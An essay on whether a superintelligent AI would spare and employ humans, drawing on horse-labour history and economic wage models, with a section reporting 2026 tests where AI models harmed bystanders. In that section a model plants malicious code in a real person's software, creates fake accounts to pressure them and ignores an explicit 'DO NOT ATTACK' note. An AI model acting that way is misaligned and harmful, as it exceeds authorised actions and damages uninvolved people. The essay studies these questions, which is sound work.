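*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts N, the number of reachable galaxies, at about four billion. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the AI would have to value humanity more than four galaxies to do it. Another reader imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it uses for itself as a gain of 1,000, and thought it would let people live, but this AI would let everyone die even if sparing them took only a trillionth of the reachable universe, the smallest share Christiano suggested. It would value eight billion lives as much as eight million stars, and with 100 billion stars in each galaxy, a trillionth of the reachable universe is 400 million stars.

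Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI is willing to give up a billionth of whatever it has. He said humans often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics consider this a human quirk that advanced AI is unlikely to share. Needing only a small share of an AI's resources helps people a great deal if AIs care in the way Greenblatt describes, but hardly at all if AIs count how many galaxies they would give up. Nobody yet knows how to predict which it will be.

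### Pets

In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, on what would happen if computers got control. He said people would survive only as long as the computers put up with them, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". A pet doesn't have to be useful, so this outcome only requires an AI that likes people enough to keep them.

An AI that liked people might still want to change them. The world has several hundred million dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves, because people mostly wanted a friendlier, more obedient animal than the wolf. Soares fears a similar outcome for humans, predicting that an AI with some affection for them would replace them with an imitation. An AI might also want only a few people, just as a family that loves dogs may keep only two and prevent them from breeding.

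The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices without regard for their interests, even if that person never uses it. By that standard, people would be unfree under even the kindest superintelligence, because they couldn't resist if it stopped being kind. This is a strong reason not to build such an AI, but it doesn't make survival any less likely.

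### Survival without power

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a more comfortable version of this future as likely. Its author expects that if AI development continues on its present course and soon leads to AGI, humanity may well survive, and live as well as its small share of resources allows, but never regain control of the universe around it. AIs would take nearly all the galaxies, and human minds could grow only as far as their allotment of matter allowed.

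Its author thinks being useless would protect people from mistreatment. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers want something from them and cruelty makes it cheaper to get. A mature superintelligence would want nothing from people, so it would have no reason to make their lives worse, but it would still need a reason to keep them around. The author hopes that training on human writing will make AIs about as considerate towards people as people would be towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would want to save such a civilisation from dying out if we could do so easily and safely.

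A commenter called this a fragile balance, since AIs would let humanity die out if they cared a little less and share power if they cared a little more. But the range in between may be quite wide. If survival takes a billionth of the AIs' resources and real power would take a thousandth, AIs could care a hundred times more or less than a middling amount and people would still be alive and powerless. The balance looks much more fragile if AIs value each extra galaxy as much as the last, because a small preference for keeping people alive would then lead them to set aside nothing for it.

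Another commenter worried that an impatient AI might use up the biosphere at once. The essay's author conceded that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone alive today die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which might save humanity's future.

### How current models treat bystanders

Tests published in 2026 give some idea of how much weight AI models put on people and animals that get in the way of a task. In July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. It also made fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine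 of the 43 runs.

The institute investigated whether the model had mistaken its victim for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples.

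Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. But GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, which makes its result hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5 and were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these models had become more considerate or attacked less only because they suspected a test.

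*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring k. It had nine models drive a tractor in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually took 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. One instruction told the models that their morality would count towards their score, without mentioning animals. Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met when given this instruction, while all six killed more than 84% without it. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could steer around obstacles.

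Christiano thinks an AI would give up a billionth of its resources by sparing humanity. One per cent of a tank of fuel is ten million times that share, so a model that won't use that much fuel to spare an animal might still give up a billionth. But about 22% of the detours took no extra fuel. If such detours were equally common in the runs without the moral instruction, the models must have driven over some animals that they could have spared without extra fuel. The instruction was also easy to undermine. Brazilek and colleagues found that adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to 18%.

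These results are poor evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people. They come from narrow tasks in which the models were trying to do what someone had asked, and a model that harms bystanders to finish a task might treat them differently if it had no task and ample resources. Developers will also train later systems differently, and those systems may change their own goals. But the tests show that a model can recognise a harm when asked about it and cause it anyway, so an AI's assurance that it cares about people would be weak evidence that it would spare them.

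## What happened to working animals

No AI has yet had to decide what to do with workers it no longer needed, but people have, and the horse is the case with the best records. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, who wrote a paper on horses as a model for humanity's future under superintelligence, traces the partnership between humans and horses back nearly 6,000 years. For most of that time, better technology led people to keep more horses. Then American farmers gave up nearly nine in ten of their horses over about forty years.

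### More machines, more horses

England's demand for horses held steady or grew after its great age of canal building began around 1750, because cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse on a towpath could pull about 50 times as much as a horse with a cart. Some observers therefore expected transport to need far fewer horses, long before any machine could replace them. Economists call their mistake the lump of labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to go round.

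Railways looked more dangerous to working horses. In 1831 the owner of a coach service foresaw "annihilation", and on some routes that was about right. The number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains could only go where there were rails, so horses carried the growing number of passengers and parcels to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Lowenstein adds that railway companies needed horses to move their own cars, and that some people later had the same fears about bicycles.

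### The collapse

The table's counts of American horses and mules come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007), and its estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors are from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

| Year | Horses and mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.0 million | No figure |
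| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 97% |

The number of working animals on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode. Horses disappeared from towns much sooner than from farms. The number living outside farms fell 82%, from about 2.1 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925.

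The change took longer on farms because early tractors could do only a few jobs. The enormous petrol tractors of the 1900s could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing corn. Engineers removed these limits one at a time. Henry Ford began mass-producing a small tractor in 1917. The Farmall of 1924 could drive between the rows and power the machine it was towing. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling loads. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything. Yet in 1940, 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

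Tractors also reduced demand for horses, which lowered their price and further slowed the switch to tractors. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse was worth less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Hay became cheaper too. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that the tractor made horses more competitive in the short run.

More demand for pulling power didn't keep horses in work this time. Between 1910 and 1960, the pulling power available on American farms grew more than four and a half times, on roughly the same area of cropland, while the part that came from animals fell by 85%. Avoiding the lump of labour fallacy, which is the mistake of assuming there is a fixed amount of work, therefore doesn't tell us who will do the work.

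Farmers didn't send most of these animals to slaughter, at least at first. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's fall in the number on farms. In 1956 the share was 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats (Csorba 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). Olmstead and Rhode think many farmers kept their old horses out of attachment after buying a tractor. The population must therefore have shrunk largely because farmers bred too few foals to replace the horses that died. An AI willing to wait could shrink a human workforce in the same way, without killing anyone.

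### The horses that came back

American horse numbers reached their low point in the 1950s, according to Kilby, and then recovered. An industry survey counted 9.2 million in 2003. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* counted 6.65 million in 2023, so numbers have probably fallen since. The US Department of Agriculture found only 3.6 million horses and ponies in 2012, but its farm census leaves out most people who keep a horse at home. Even by the industry's count, the country has gone from about one horse or mule for every four people in 1915 to one horse for every 50 in 2023.

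Few horses in the recovered population plough or haul. Of the 9.2 million, US Equestrian lists 3.9 million for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, with the rest under "other". National figures for traditional work are hard to find, but the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that about 3% of the horses in that state's households do it. Most of the remaining jobs, such as racing and giving pony rides, require a horse.

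Many of today's horses are also a different sort from the old working animals. American breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, while the mules and heavy horses that had pulled ploughs became rare. Horse numbers recovered because people liked riding and racing, so they bred the animals that were good at it. An AI that liked people might be just as selective about which people it kept.

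Lowenstein takes the collapse as a warning about affection. He says people are very fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep devoting huge amounts of land to growing their feed. In 1915 American horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland, around a quarter of all the cropland harvested, and farm animals grazed roughly another 80 million acres of pasture. People who refuse to give up a quarter of the harvest for animals with no work to do may still be willing to give up a little. Americans now own or lease 12.5 million acres for horses, though they could do without nearly all of these animals. The history of the horse therefore shows that mild affection won't support a large population when that takes a large share of resources, but it is poor evidence about an AI that could spare humanity with a billionth of its resources.

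### From horses to workers

Butler compared people to horses in 1863, when the number of horses was still rising. He meant it partly as a comfort, since owners look after useful animals. The economist Wassily Leontief used the comparison as a warning in 1966, after the number of horses had collapsed, and no earlier version of that warning is well known. He pointed out that in 1910 the horse was still indispensable for farming, transport and war, even after decades of rapid technological change. By 1960 it was obsolete in all three, so its long record of remaining useful as new machines arrived had not predicted the effect of the next one.

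For a while Leontief seemed to be right about people too. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, and he wrote that year of a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. But that trend ended, and unemployment has mostly stayed far below 10% since. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that most economists now scoff at the analogy because of these failed predictions.

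The failure counts against Leontief's timing more than his reasoning. Someone who predicted in 1830 that engines would replace horses would have looked foolish for the next ninety years. Lowenstein says people who made such predictions were right in the long run, but underestimated how hard it would be to replace horses in every job and how much a growing economy would increase demand for them in the meantime. To judge whether people will go the same way, we need to know why engines replaced horses when canals and railways had not.

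### Why the horse lost

Writers give several explanations, which conflict less than they seem to because each is mainly about a different term in the test V − U − D > B.

The simplest explanation for the decline of working horses is that engines made a horse's work worth less than its upkeep. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor for a fifth of a day, long enough to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $1 a day to the farmer, who should keep it if its daily upkeep is 80 cents and get rid of it if its upkeep is $1.20.

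A reader of that essay asked why horses had become less worth keeping, given that a horse could plough as much in 1930 as in 1910 and the price of hay had halved. The author replied that the reason was probably the other expenses, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's time, which had not become cheaper. Official figures suggest that the time alone was considerable. In 1944, American farmers spent 792 million hours looking after about 12.6 million horses and mules, or around 63 hours an animal. A horse needs this care, and its feed, whether or not it works. By 1956, according to Csorba, about two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year.

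If this account is right, cheap food wouldn't be enough to keep people employed. An AI might grow food for almost nothing and still find people too expensive, because they need housing, supervision and about twenty years of care before they can do a full day's work.

Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, emphasizes what else people could do with the resources that horses used. He thinks horses lost out because they took up urban land for stables, and human time and effort, which people could use more profitably once they had motor vehicles. He doesn't think food was the important resource, since calories were getting cheaper. The rapid disappearance of town horses fits this explanation, but it would also fit the simpler one that cars suited towns especially well. Smith probably underestimates the importance of feed. Its price fell partly because there were fewer horses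 to eat it, and farmers had good uses for the land freed from growing it, including raising dairy cows and beef cattle.

If Smith is right, people will be safe as long as they and the machines need different things, which is why he worries more about energy than computing power. But probably nobody in 1850 would have guessed that horses would be replaced partly because their stables took up space. An AI and humanity might similarly come into conflict over something that seems unimportant now, such as cooling water or quiet parts of the radio spectrum.

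Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people are in a much better position than horses were, because AI will be a less perfect substitute for people than engines were for horses. In economics, an AI would be a perfect substitute for people if it could replace the same number of them, say ten, at every task. If it could replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it would be an imperfect substitute, and people and AI could both gain by specialising. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other. He says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in.

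The history of the tractor doesn't fit this very well. For about thirty years tractors were good at ploughing and bad at weeding and hauling, so many farms kept both tractors and horses. This specialisation kept horses in work for longer, but it ended as engineers made tractors better at one task after another. Tabarrok's argument depends on a lasting gap between people and AI. He mentions that the gap might not last if AI stops getting cleverer but robots improve a great deal and catch up with people at physical work.

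Tabarrok also says that horses couldn't use technology, whereas people become more productive as their tools improve. The claim about horses is too strong, since a canal made a horse 50 times as productive at moving goods. But once tractors arrived, only the farmer could drive them. People have repeatedly moved to new jobs in this way. Tabarrok expects them to do so again by running firms staffed by AI, but that would help only if AI didn't run such firms better by itself.

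Another reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggested that horses may have become less productive because people rebuilt the world for cars. Nobody can now ride to the supermarket and tie up a horse outside. On farms, manufacturers designed new harvesting machines to run off a tractor's engine, and these worked less well behind a team of horses. The reader suggested that people whose jobs consist mostly of talking to colleagues could have the same problem. If AIs replaced 99% of the colleagues, the remaining person would get less done despite being just as able as before. On this account, people could stop being useful long before AI was better than them at every individual task, and this would be hard to reverse because someone would first have to rebuild the old offices and roads.

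### Why people don't hire ants

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops, finding leaks behind walls or leaving the kitchen when asked. She thinks the common argument that AI won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants, overlooks this.

To show that the wages would be affordable, Grace estimates the cost of hiring ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs about $3, and Grace rounds the wage up to $5 a day to tempt the ants away from foraging. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. Some ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of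 crumbs in a day.

The figures are very rough and can't all describe the same colony, since a million ants that ate 2 kilograms a day would starve on 70 grams. The mismatch helps Grace's case, though, because 70 grams would feed 35,000 ants, and the same weight of sugar would cost about ten cents.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Ants can't understand an offer, and may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to people, so the comparison with ants doesn't show that it would have no use for people. But Grace accepts that humans would eventually be worse than AI at everything, whereas ants can still do many things that people can't. An AI that could talk to ants might keep trading with them for longer than with us.

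Some replies discussed what a trade requires once both sides can talk. One critic listed four conditions for trading with ants. People would need a cheap way to communicate with the ants, and the ants would have to keep their side of the bargain and do useful jobs reliably. People would also have to lack any better technology for those jobs, including ants engineered to eat less and accept lower pay. The critic thought humans would fail the last condition with a superintelligence. If so, humans who could talk to a superintelligence would still face the argument about robots and mechanics.

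Another reply was that people communicate with many animals but rarely trade with them. A film dog may earn its trainer millions and get only a biscuit. When animals won't cooperate, people breed more cooperative ones, as they did in turning wolves into dogs. Keeping a chimpanzee in a laboratory costs more than $20,000 a year, and the same critic doubted that one could do any job worth that much, especially since it might attack its keeper at any moment.

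People would be far easier to instruct than chimpanzees, but they can be dangerous too. Another commenter thought an AI might avoid hiring them for that reason. Suppose a human worker brings an AI a net gain of 100 a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that the worker will sabotage something worth 20,000. The expected loss is 200 a year, so the AI does better without the worker. To reduce that risk, it would have to search and supervise people closely, which would also use resources.

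### Animals still at work

Some animals still work because no machine does the whole job as well. Airport machines can identify traces of explosives, but somebody usually has to swab a bag and put the swab in the machine. A detection dog can pick up a scent in a moving crowd and follow it to its source. Engineers have been working on electronic noses since the 1980s, and in laboratories some sensors can match dogs at detecting particular chemicals. It is harder to build a machine that can also move about, pick out one smell from hundreds of others and decide where to sniff next.

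African giant pouched rats have a similar advantage in clearing landmines. They smell the explosive and ignore the scrap metal that triggers a metal detector, and they are too light to set off most mines.

These examples support the idea that an AI could keep people for a few skills that are hard to copy, but they involve few animals. The US agency that runs airport security has roughly a thousand dog teams, in a country with about 90 million dogs. Nearly all the other dogs live with people who like having them around and would keep them even if someone built a perfect electronic nose.

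Far more animals still work because the people who use them can't afford a machine. Csorba noticed this in the United States, where farmers in parts of the South kept using horses and mules longest. Labour there was cheap, and a farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco had too little work for a tractor to justify buying one. Conditions are similar in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Animal charities usually estimate that more than 100 million horses, donkeys and mules work in poorer countries, carrying water, bricks and crops. Ethiopia alone has roughly ten million donkeys.

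A technology can exist for a century without replacing the animals it could replace. Ethiopian farmers, for example, still use donkeys because they can't afford machines. An AI short of robots would likewise have to leave many jobs to people, and might start by automating the places where robots were most productive. But an AI that controlled the world's factories would get richer faster than those farmers, so the shortage would probably protect human workers for less time.

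Being useful has sometimes been bad for donkeys. Their hides supply the gelatin for ejiao, a traditional Chinese medicine, and demand for it has made many working donkeys worth more dead than alive. In 2024 African governments agreed to ban the slaughter of donkeys for their skins.

The Amish, a North American religious community that limits its use of modern machinery, still farm with horses although they could afford tractors. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* joked that, to a horse, the Amish are an aligned superintelligence. Their horses do useful work, but they have that work only because of their owners' beliefs and would lose it if those beliefs changed.

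### How people differ from horses

People have several advantages over horses. A person can learn a new job from a conversation and say what would make the work easier. People can also save money, own shares in the machines that replace them and vote for governments that restrict those machines. Because people can organise, removing them against their will would take more effort than breeding fewer foals.

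Most of these advantages are strongest while people are still in charge. Lowenstein wants people to use that time to slow or stop the development of advanced AI. Once an AI could decide humanity's fate, shares and votes would matter only if it chose to respect them. People's ability to learn would still be valuable, but they would have to compete with machines that could copy a new skill to every robot at once.

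In other ways, people may be worse placed than horses were. An engine could pull things, but it couldn't drive itself, repair itself or think of new uses for itself, so it left much work for others. People usually did this work, though for most of the nineteenth century horses often did some too, because trains couldn't leave their rails. An AGI could do most of this kind of work itself.

Human engineers also needed about thirty years to turn a clumsy replacement for the steam plough into a tractor that could do every job on a farm. An AI that could do engineering might improve its own robots much faster, leaving people less time than horses had to find other work. When horses were no longer useful for work, people still enjoyed riding them, but an AI might have no similar reason to keep humans.

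## Whether a person's work would cover the cost of keeping a person

A horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as its grandparents had, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of keeping it. People could end up in the same position, able to do useful work but earning too little from it to buy food. Much of the disagreement about useful servants is over whether wages would stay above subsistence, because an indifferent AI would not make up the shortfall.

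Wages are relevant even if an AI never pays any. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output, minus the cost of directing them. Farmers have to outbid everyone else who wants the same land and energy, so the price of food reflects what else those resources could have produced. If a person's wage can't buy their food, someone else has a more valuable use for the resources needed to produce it. An AI that owned everything would reach the same answer with the test V − U − D > B.

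### Barnett's argument from fixed land

In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett considers an AGI that could replace people at every task, including physical tasks and any that people might invent later. He uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

Y is total output and A is the level of technology. L is labour, which includes AI workers as well as people. K is capital, such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything nobody can make more of. The exponents are positive and a + b + c = 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output, as adding a second identical Earth would.

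The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = ∂Y/∂L = a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c

Suppose AI workers and machines multiply until L and K are both n times as large, while A and W stay the same. The wage changes by a factor of n^(a−1) × n^b, or n^(a+b−1). Since a + b = 1 − c,

new wage = old wage × n^(−c)

Each worker has as much machinery as before but only 1/n as much land, so one more worker adds less. The table shows what happens when labour and capital grow a thousandfold.

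| Value of c | New wage, as a share of the old one | Improvement in technology (A) that would restore the old wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 2-fold |
| 0.3 | 13%, or about an eighth | 8-fold |

Wages therefore depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset crowding. If labour and capital doubled every year, A would have to grow by 7% a year to keep wages constant if c were 0.1, and by 23% if c were 0.3. In rich countries, A has lately grown by about 1% a year or less, though AI researchers could make it grow much faster.

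The value of c matters even more for whether wages would fall to subsistence. For a wage of $50,000 a year to fall to $1,000, which is close to the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, labour and capital would have to grow about 460,000-fold if c is 0.3, or about 10¹⁷-fold if c is 0.1.

Wages could also fall sooner, because AI could add labour faster than people can build physical capital. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. If a is 0.6 and AI made labour ten times as plentiful before anyone had built more factories or railways, wages would fall by 60%. They would recover as capital caught up.

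### What the wage would buy

The wage in the formula is an amount of output in general, but people have to eat, and growing food takes land. The yearly rent on a unit of land is cY/W, by the same reasoning that gives a wage of aY/L. Dividing one by the other gives

wage / rent = (a / c) × (W / L)

In this formula, technology does not affect how much land a wage can rent, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If L grows a thousandfold, a year's wage will rent a thousandth as much land as before, whatever the value of c.

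American cropland rents for roughly $160 an acre a year, and the world has about half an acre of cropland per person, so at that rate the land that feeds one worker rents for about $80 a year. If c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, total output and rents both rise about 500-fold. A worker who used to earn $50,000 would then earn $25,000, while the half acre would rent for $40,000. A twofold improvement in technology would restore the old wage but also raise the rent to $80,000.

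This is much worse than the halved wage suggests. The example also assumes that AIs would want farmland as much as any other land, but they might do just as well in deserts, at sea or in space. People might also learn to grow food on much less land. If they needed only a hundredth of the half acre, the rent would be $400, which a worker could easily afford. In Barnett's own, more extreme example, AIs use so much of the land in the solar system for computers that a person can no longer earn enough to eat.

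### Barnett's odds and his optimism

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the formula. He considers the first figure somewhat low, because he thinks technology may keep raising wages for many years after AGI arrives.

He cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for optimism. For thousands of years before it, populations grew until scarce farmland pushed wages down to subsistence. Then innovation began to outpace population growth, and wages rose well above subsistence. AGI could speed up innovation again. Laws might also protect human workers, some customers might prefer people, and it may take a long time before anyone trusts AI to govern or manage.

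Barnett doesn't expect technological progress to offset the downward pressure of more AI workers on wages forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must eventually slow down, and after that, more AI workers would mean lower wages. This is a good argument that productivity growth has a limit, but it gives little indication of when we would reach it. The example spans 30,000 years, so the limit could be far beyond Barnett's 100 years.

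The slowdown would be worse for people than it was in the past because wages could stay below subsistence. When all workers were human and wages fell below that level, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If the world had eight trillion AI workers and eight billion people, the death of half of humanity would reduce the labour supply by only 0.05%, and wages would hardly change. They could keep falling until they reached the cost of running an AI worker.

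### A collapse near the end of automation

The sudden collapse in wages that Noah Smith mentions comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which wages may rise for a long time before collapsing. The paper divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing it takes to automate them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first and work upwards. As long as people are scarce in the remaining tasks, automation can raise their wages, because the machines produce more of everything that complements human work.

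Eventually so many people crowd into the remaining tasks that labour stops being scarce. If K and L are the amounts of capital and labour, this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K / (K + L)

Once the share of tasks that machines can do passes a threshold, a worker earns no more than the machinery that could replace them. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. At the threshold, only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks, but they are no longer scarce. The long rise in wages would give people little warning of the drop, as with horses before the tractor.

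When wages collapse depends on how quickly machines improve and how quickly people build more of them. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the end. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks at once but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

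In Korinek and Suh's simulation of slow, steady automation that never reaches every task, wages grow forever. But when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of total output, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building, so capital can't keep up with automation.

### Wages tied to the value of computing

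Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also assumes that machines can eventually do everything, but he is more optimistic about wages. He distinguishes **bottleneck work**, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from **supplementary work**, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, growing food and doing science, while his possible examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, literature and the work of academic economists.

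In his model, AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have the comparative advantage. Suppose only people maintained power lines. An economy a hundred times larger would need far more maintenance than a fixed number of people could provide, so computers would have to do some of it. Once they do, a person's maintenance work is worth whatever the computing it saves could have produced elsewhere. For a person with skill s, Restrepo writes

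wage = A × CEU(s)

CEU, or "compute-equivalent units", is the amount of computing power needed to replace the person, and A is now the output that one unit of computing power can produce. If the computing power that could replace an electrician for an hour would otherwise produce $30 of output, the electrician earns $30 an hour. Supplementary workers who have not been replaced earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. A potter might earn $15 an hour and keep the job because the computing power needed to replace them is worth $40.

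Restrepo argues that people's share of total income would become very small, and that if half of humanity stopped working, "we would not be missed". He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to that computing power.

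A tiny share of a vast economy could still be a good income. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* compares labour's falling share to Italians' share of world income, which is smaller than everyone else's combined but doesn't make any Italian poor. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before. If a small group of workers moved to an island without AI and produced more there in the old way than they had earned in the AI economy, total output would rise. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages must be at least as high as what they would produce on the island.

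The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if the economy needs other finite resources, because the islanders would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even if wages fell, the total of wages and land rents would rise, and people own the land.

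### When full automation would raise wages

The economist Philip Trammell reached a less gloomy view than Barnett from similar assumptions. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (February 2025), he argues against the common worry that nobody would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a robot can do valuable work with a kilowatt-hour, people will pay a lot for kilowatt-hours. The owners of power stations would get rich, but wages needn't fall.

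Trammell shows that AI's effect on wages depends on how completely it replaces people and on how much output grows when labour and capital both double.

| If labour and capital both double, output... | AI replaces people well but not perfectly | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles, for example because land is fixed | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
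| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's pessimistic case is in the top right-hand corner. Trammell thinks fixed resources have a weak effect today because only a small share of output pays for natural resources, but he limits this claim to economies not too different from the present one. An economy with a thousand times as much labour and capital would be very different. A commenter on the essay, evidently Barnett, mentioned having recently written an article about AGI and wages and said that the two of them had set out almost exactly the same conditions. They differ in how likely they think those conditions are.

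Trammell also disputes how low wages fall in Korinek and Suh's model. To describe full automation, they had to extend a formula fitted to today's economy, and he argues that equally reasonable extensions would give very different wages. He says Korinek agreed in discussion that they had no particular justification for the one they chose. This weakens their prediction of wages after full automation, but the formula alone doesn't show that wages would be high either.

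Wages can fall even without a fixed resource. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that labour and capital have so far complemented each other, since hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. But if machines can work alone, their owners may stop making hammers. In a simple version of a formula from his essay on wages, the economy divides its capital K between machines that work alone and tools for people, T:

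Y = M(K − T) + √(T × B × L)

M is the productivity of machines that work alone, B is the productivity of people, and L here includes only people. Output is highest when equipment is divided so that people have tools worth BL/4M², which gives them a wage of B/4M. If M doubles, the value of their tools falls to a quarter and their wage halves. Wages rise only if people's productivity grows faster than the machines'. An AI in charge of the world's factories would face the same choice when deciding whether to build a tractor for a human driver or one that drives itself.

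### Work that people value because a person does it

Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. In June 2026 Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Imas calls this kind of work the "relational sector", and it includes much more than ballet and live music. AI might do nine of the ten tasks in a doctor's job, but the doctor still has a job if patients will pay more for a person to explain the diagnosis and support them.

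In an experiment using real money, Imas and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more for a print made by a person than for one made by AI. With 500 copies, offers for the human print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print stayed about the same. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist, while they already saw AI art as a commodity. Fortune (2026) reports that in another experiment, by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people would pay about twice as much for the same product after learning that some others, chosen at random, couldn't buy it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, AI involvement in making the product greatly reduced this premium.

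These results show that people care who made a thing, at least for some things. They don't show how much of their income people would spend on things made or done by people, and Imas says there is no data to answer that. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have the equivalent of a team of the world's best at any time, or refuse to let AI treat a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

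Trammell's central prediction is that spending on human work will stay a small part of the economy. He imagines an economist in Mongolia several centuries ago predicting the effects of automation. This economist might have expected people to soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible.

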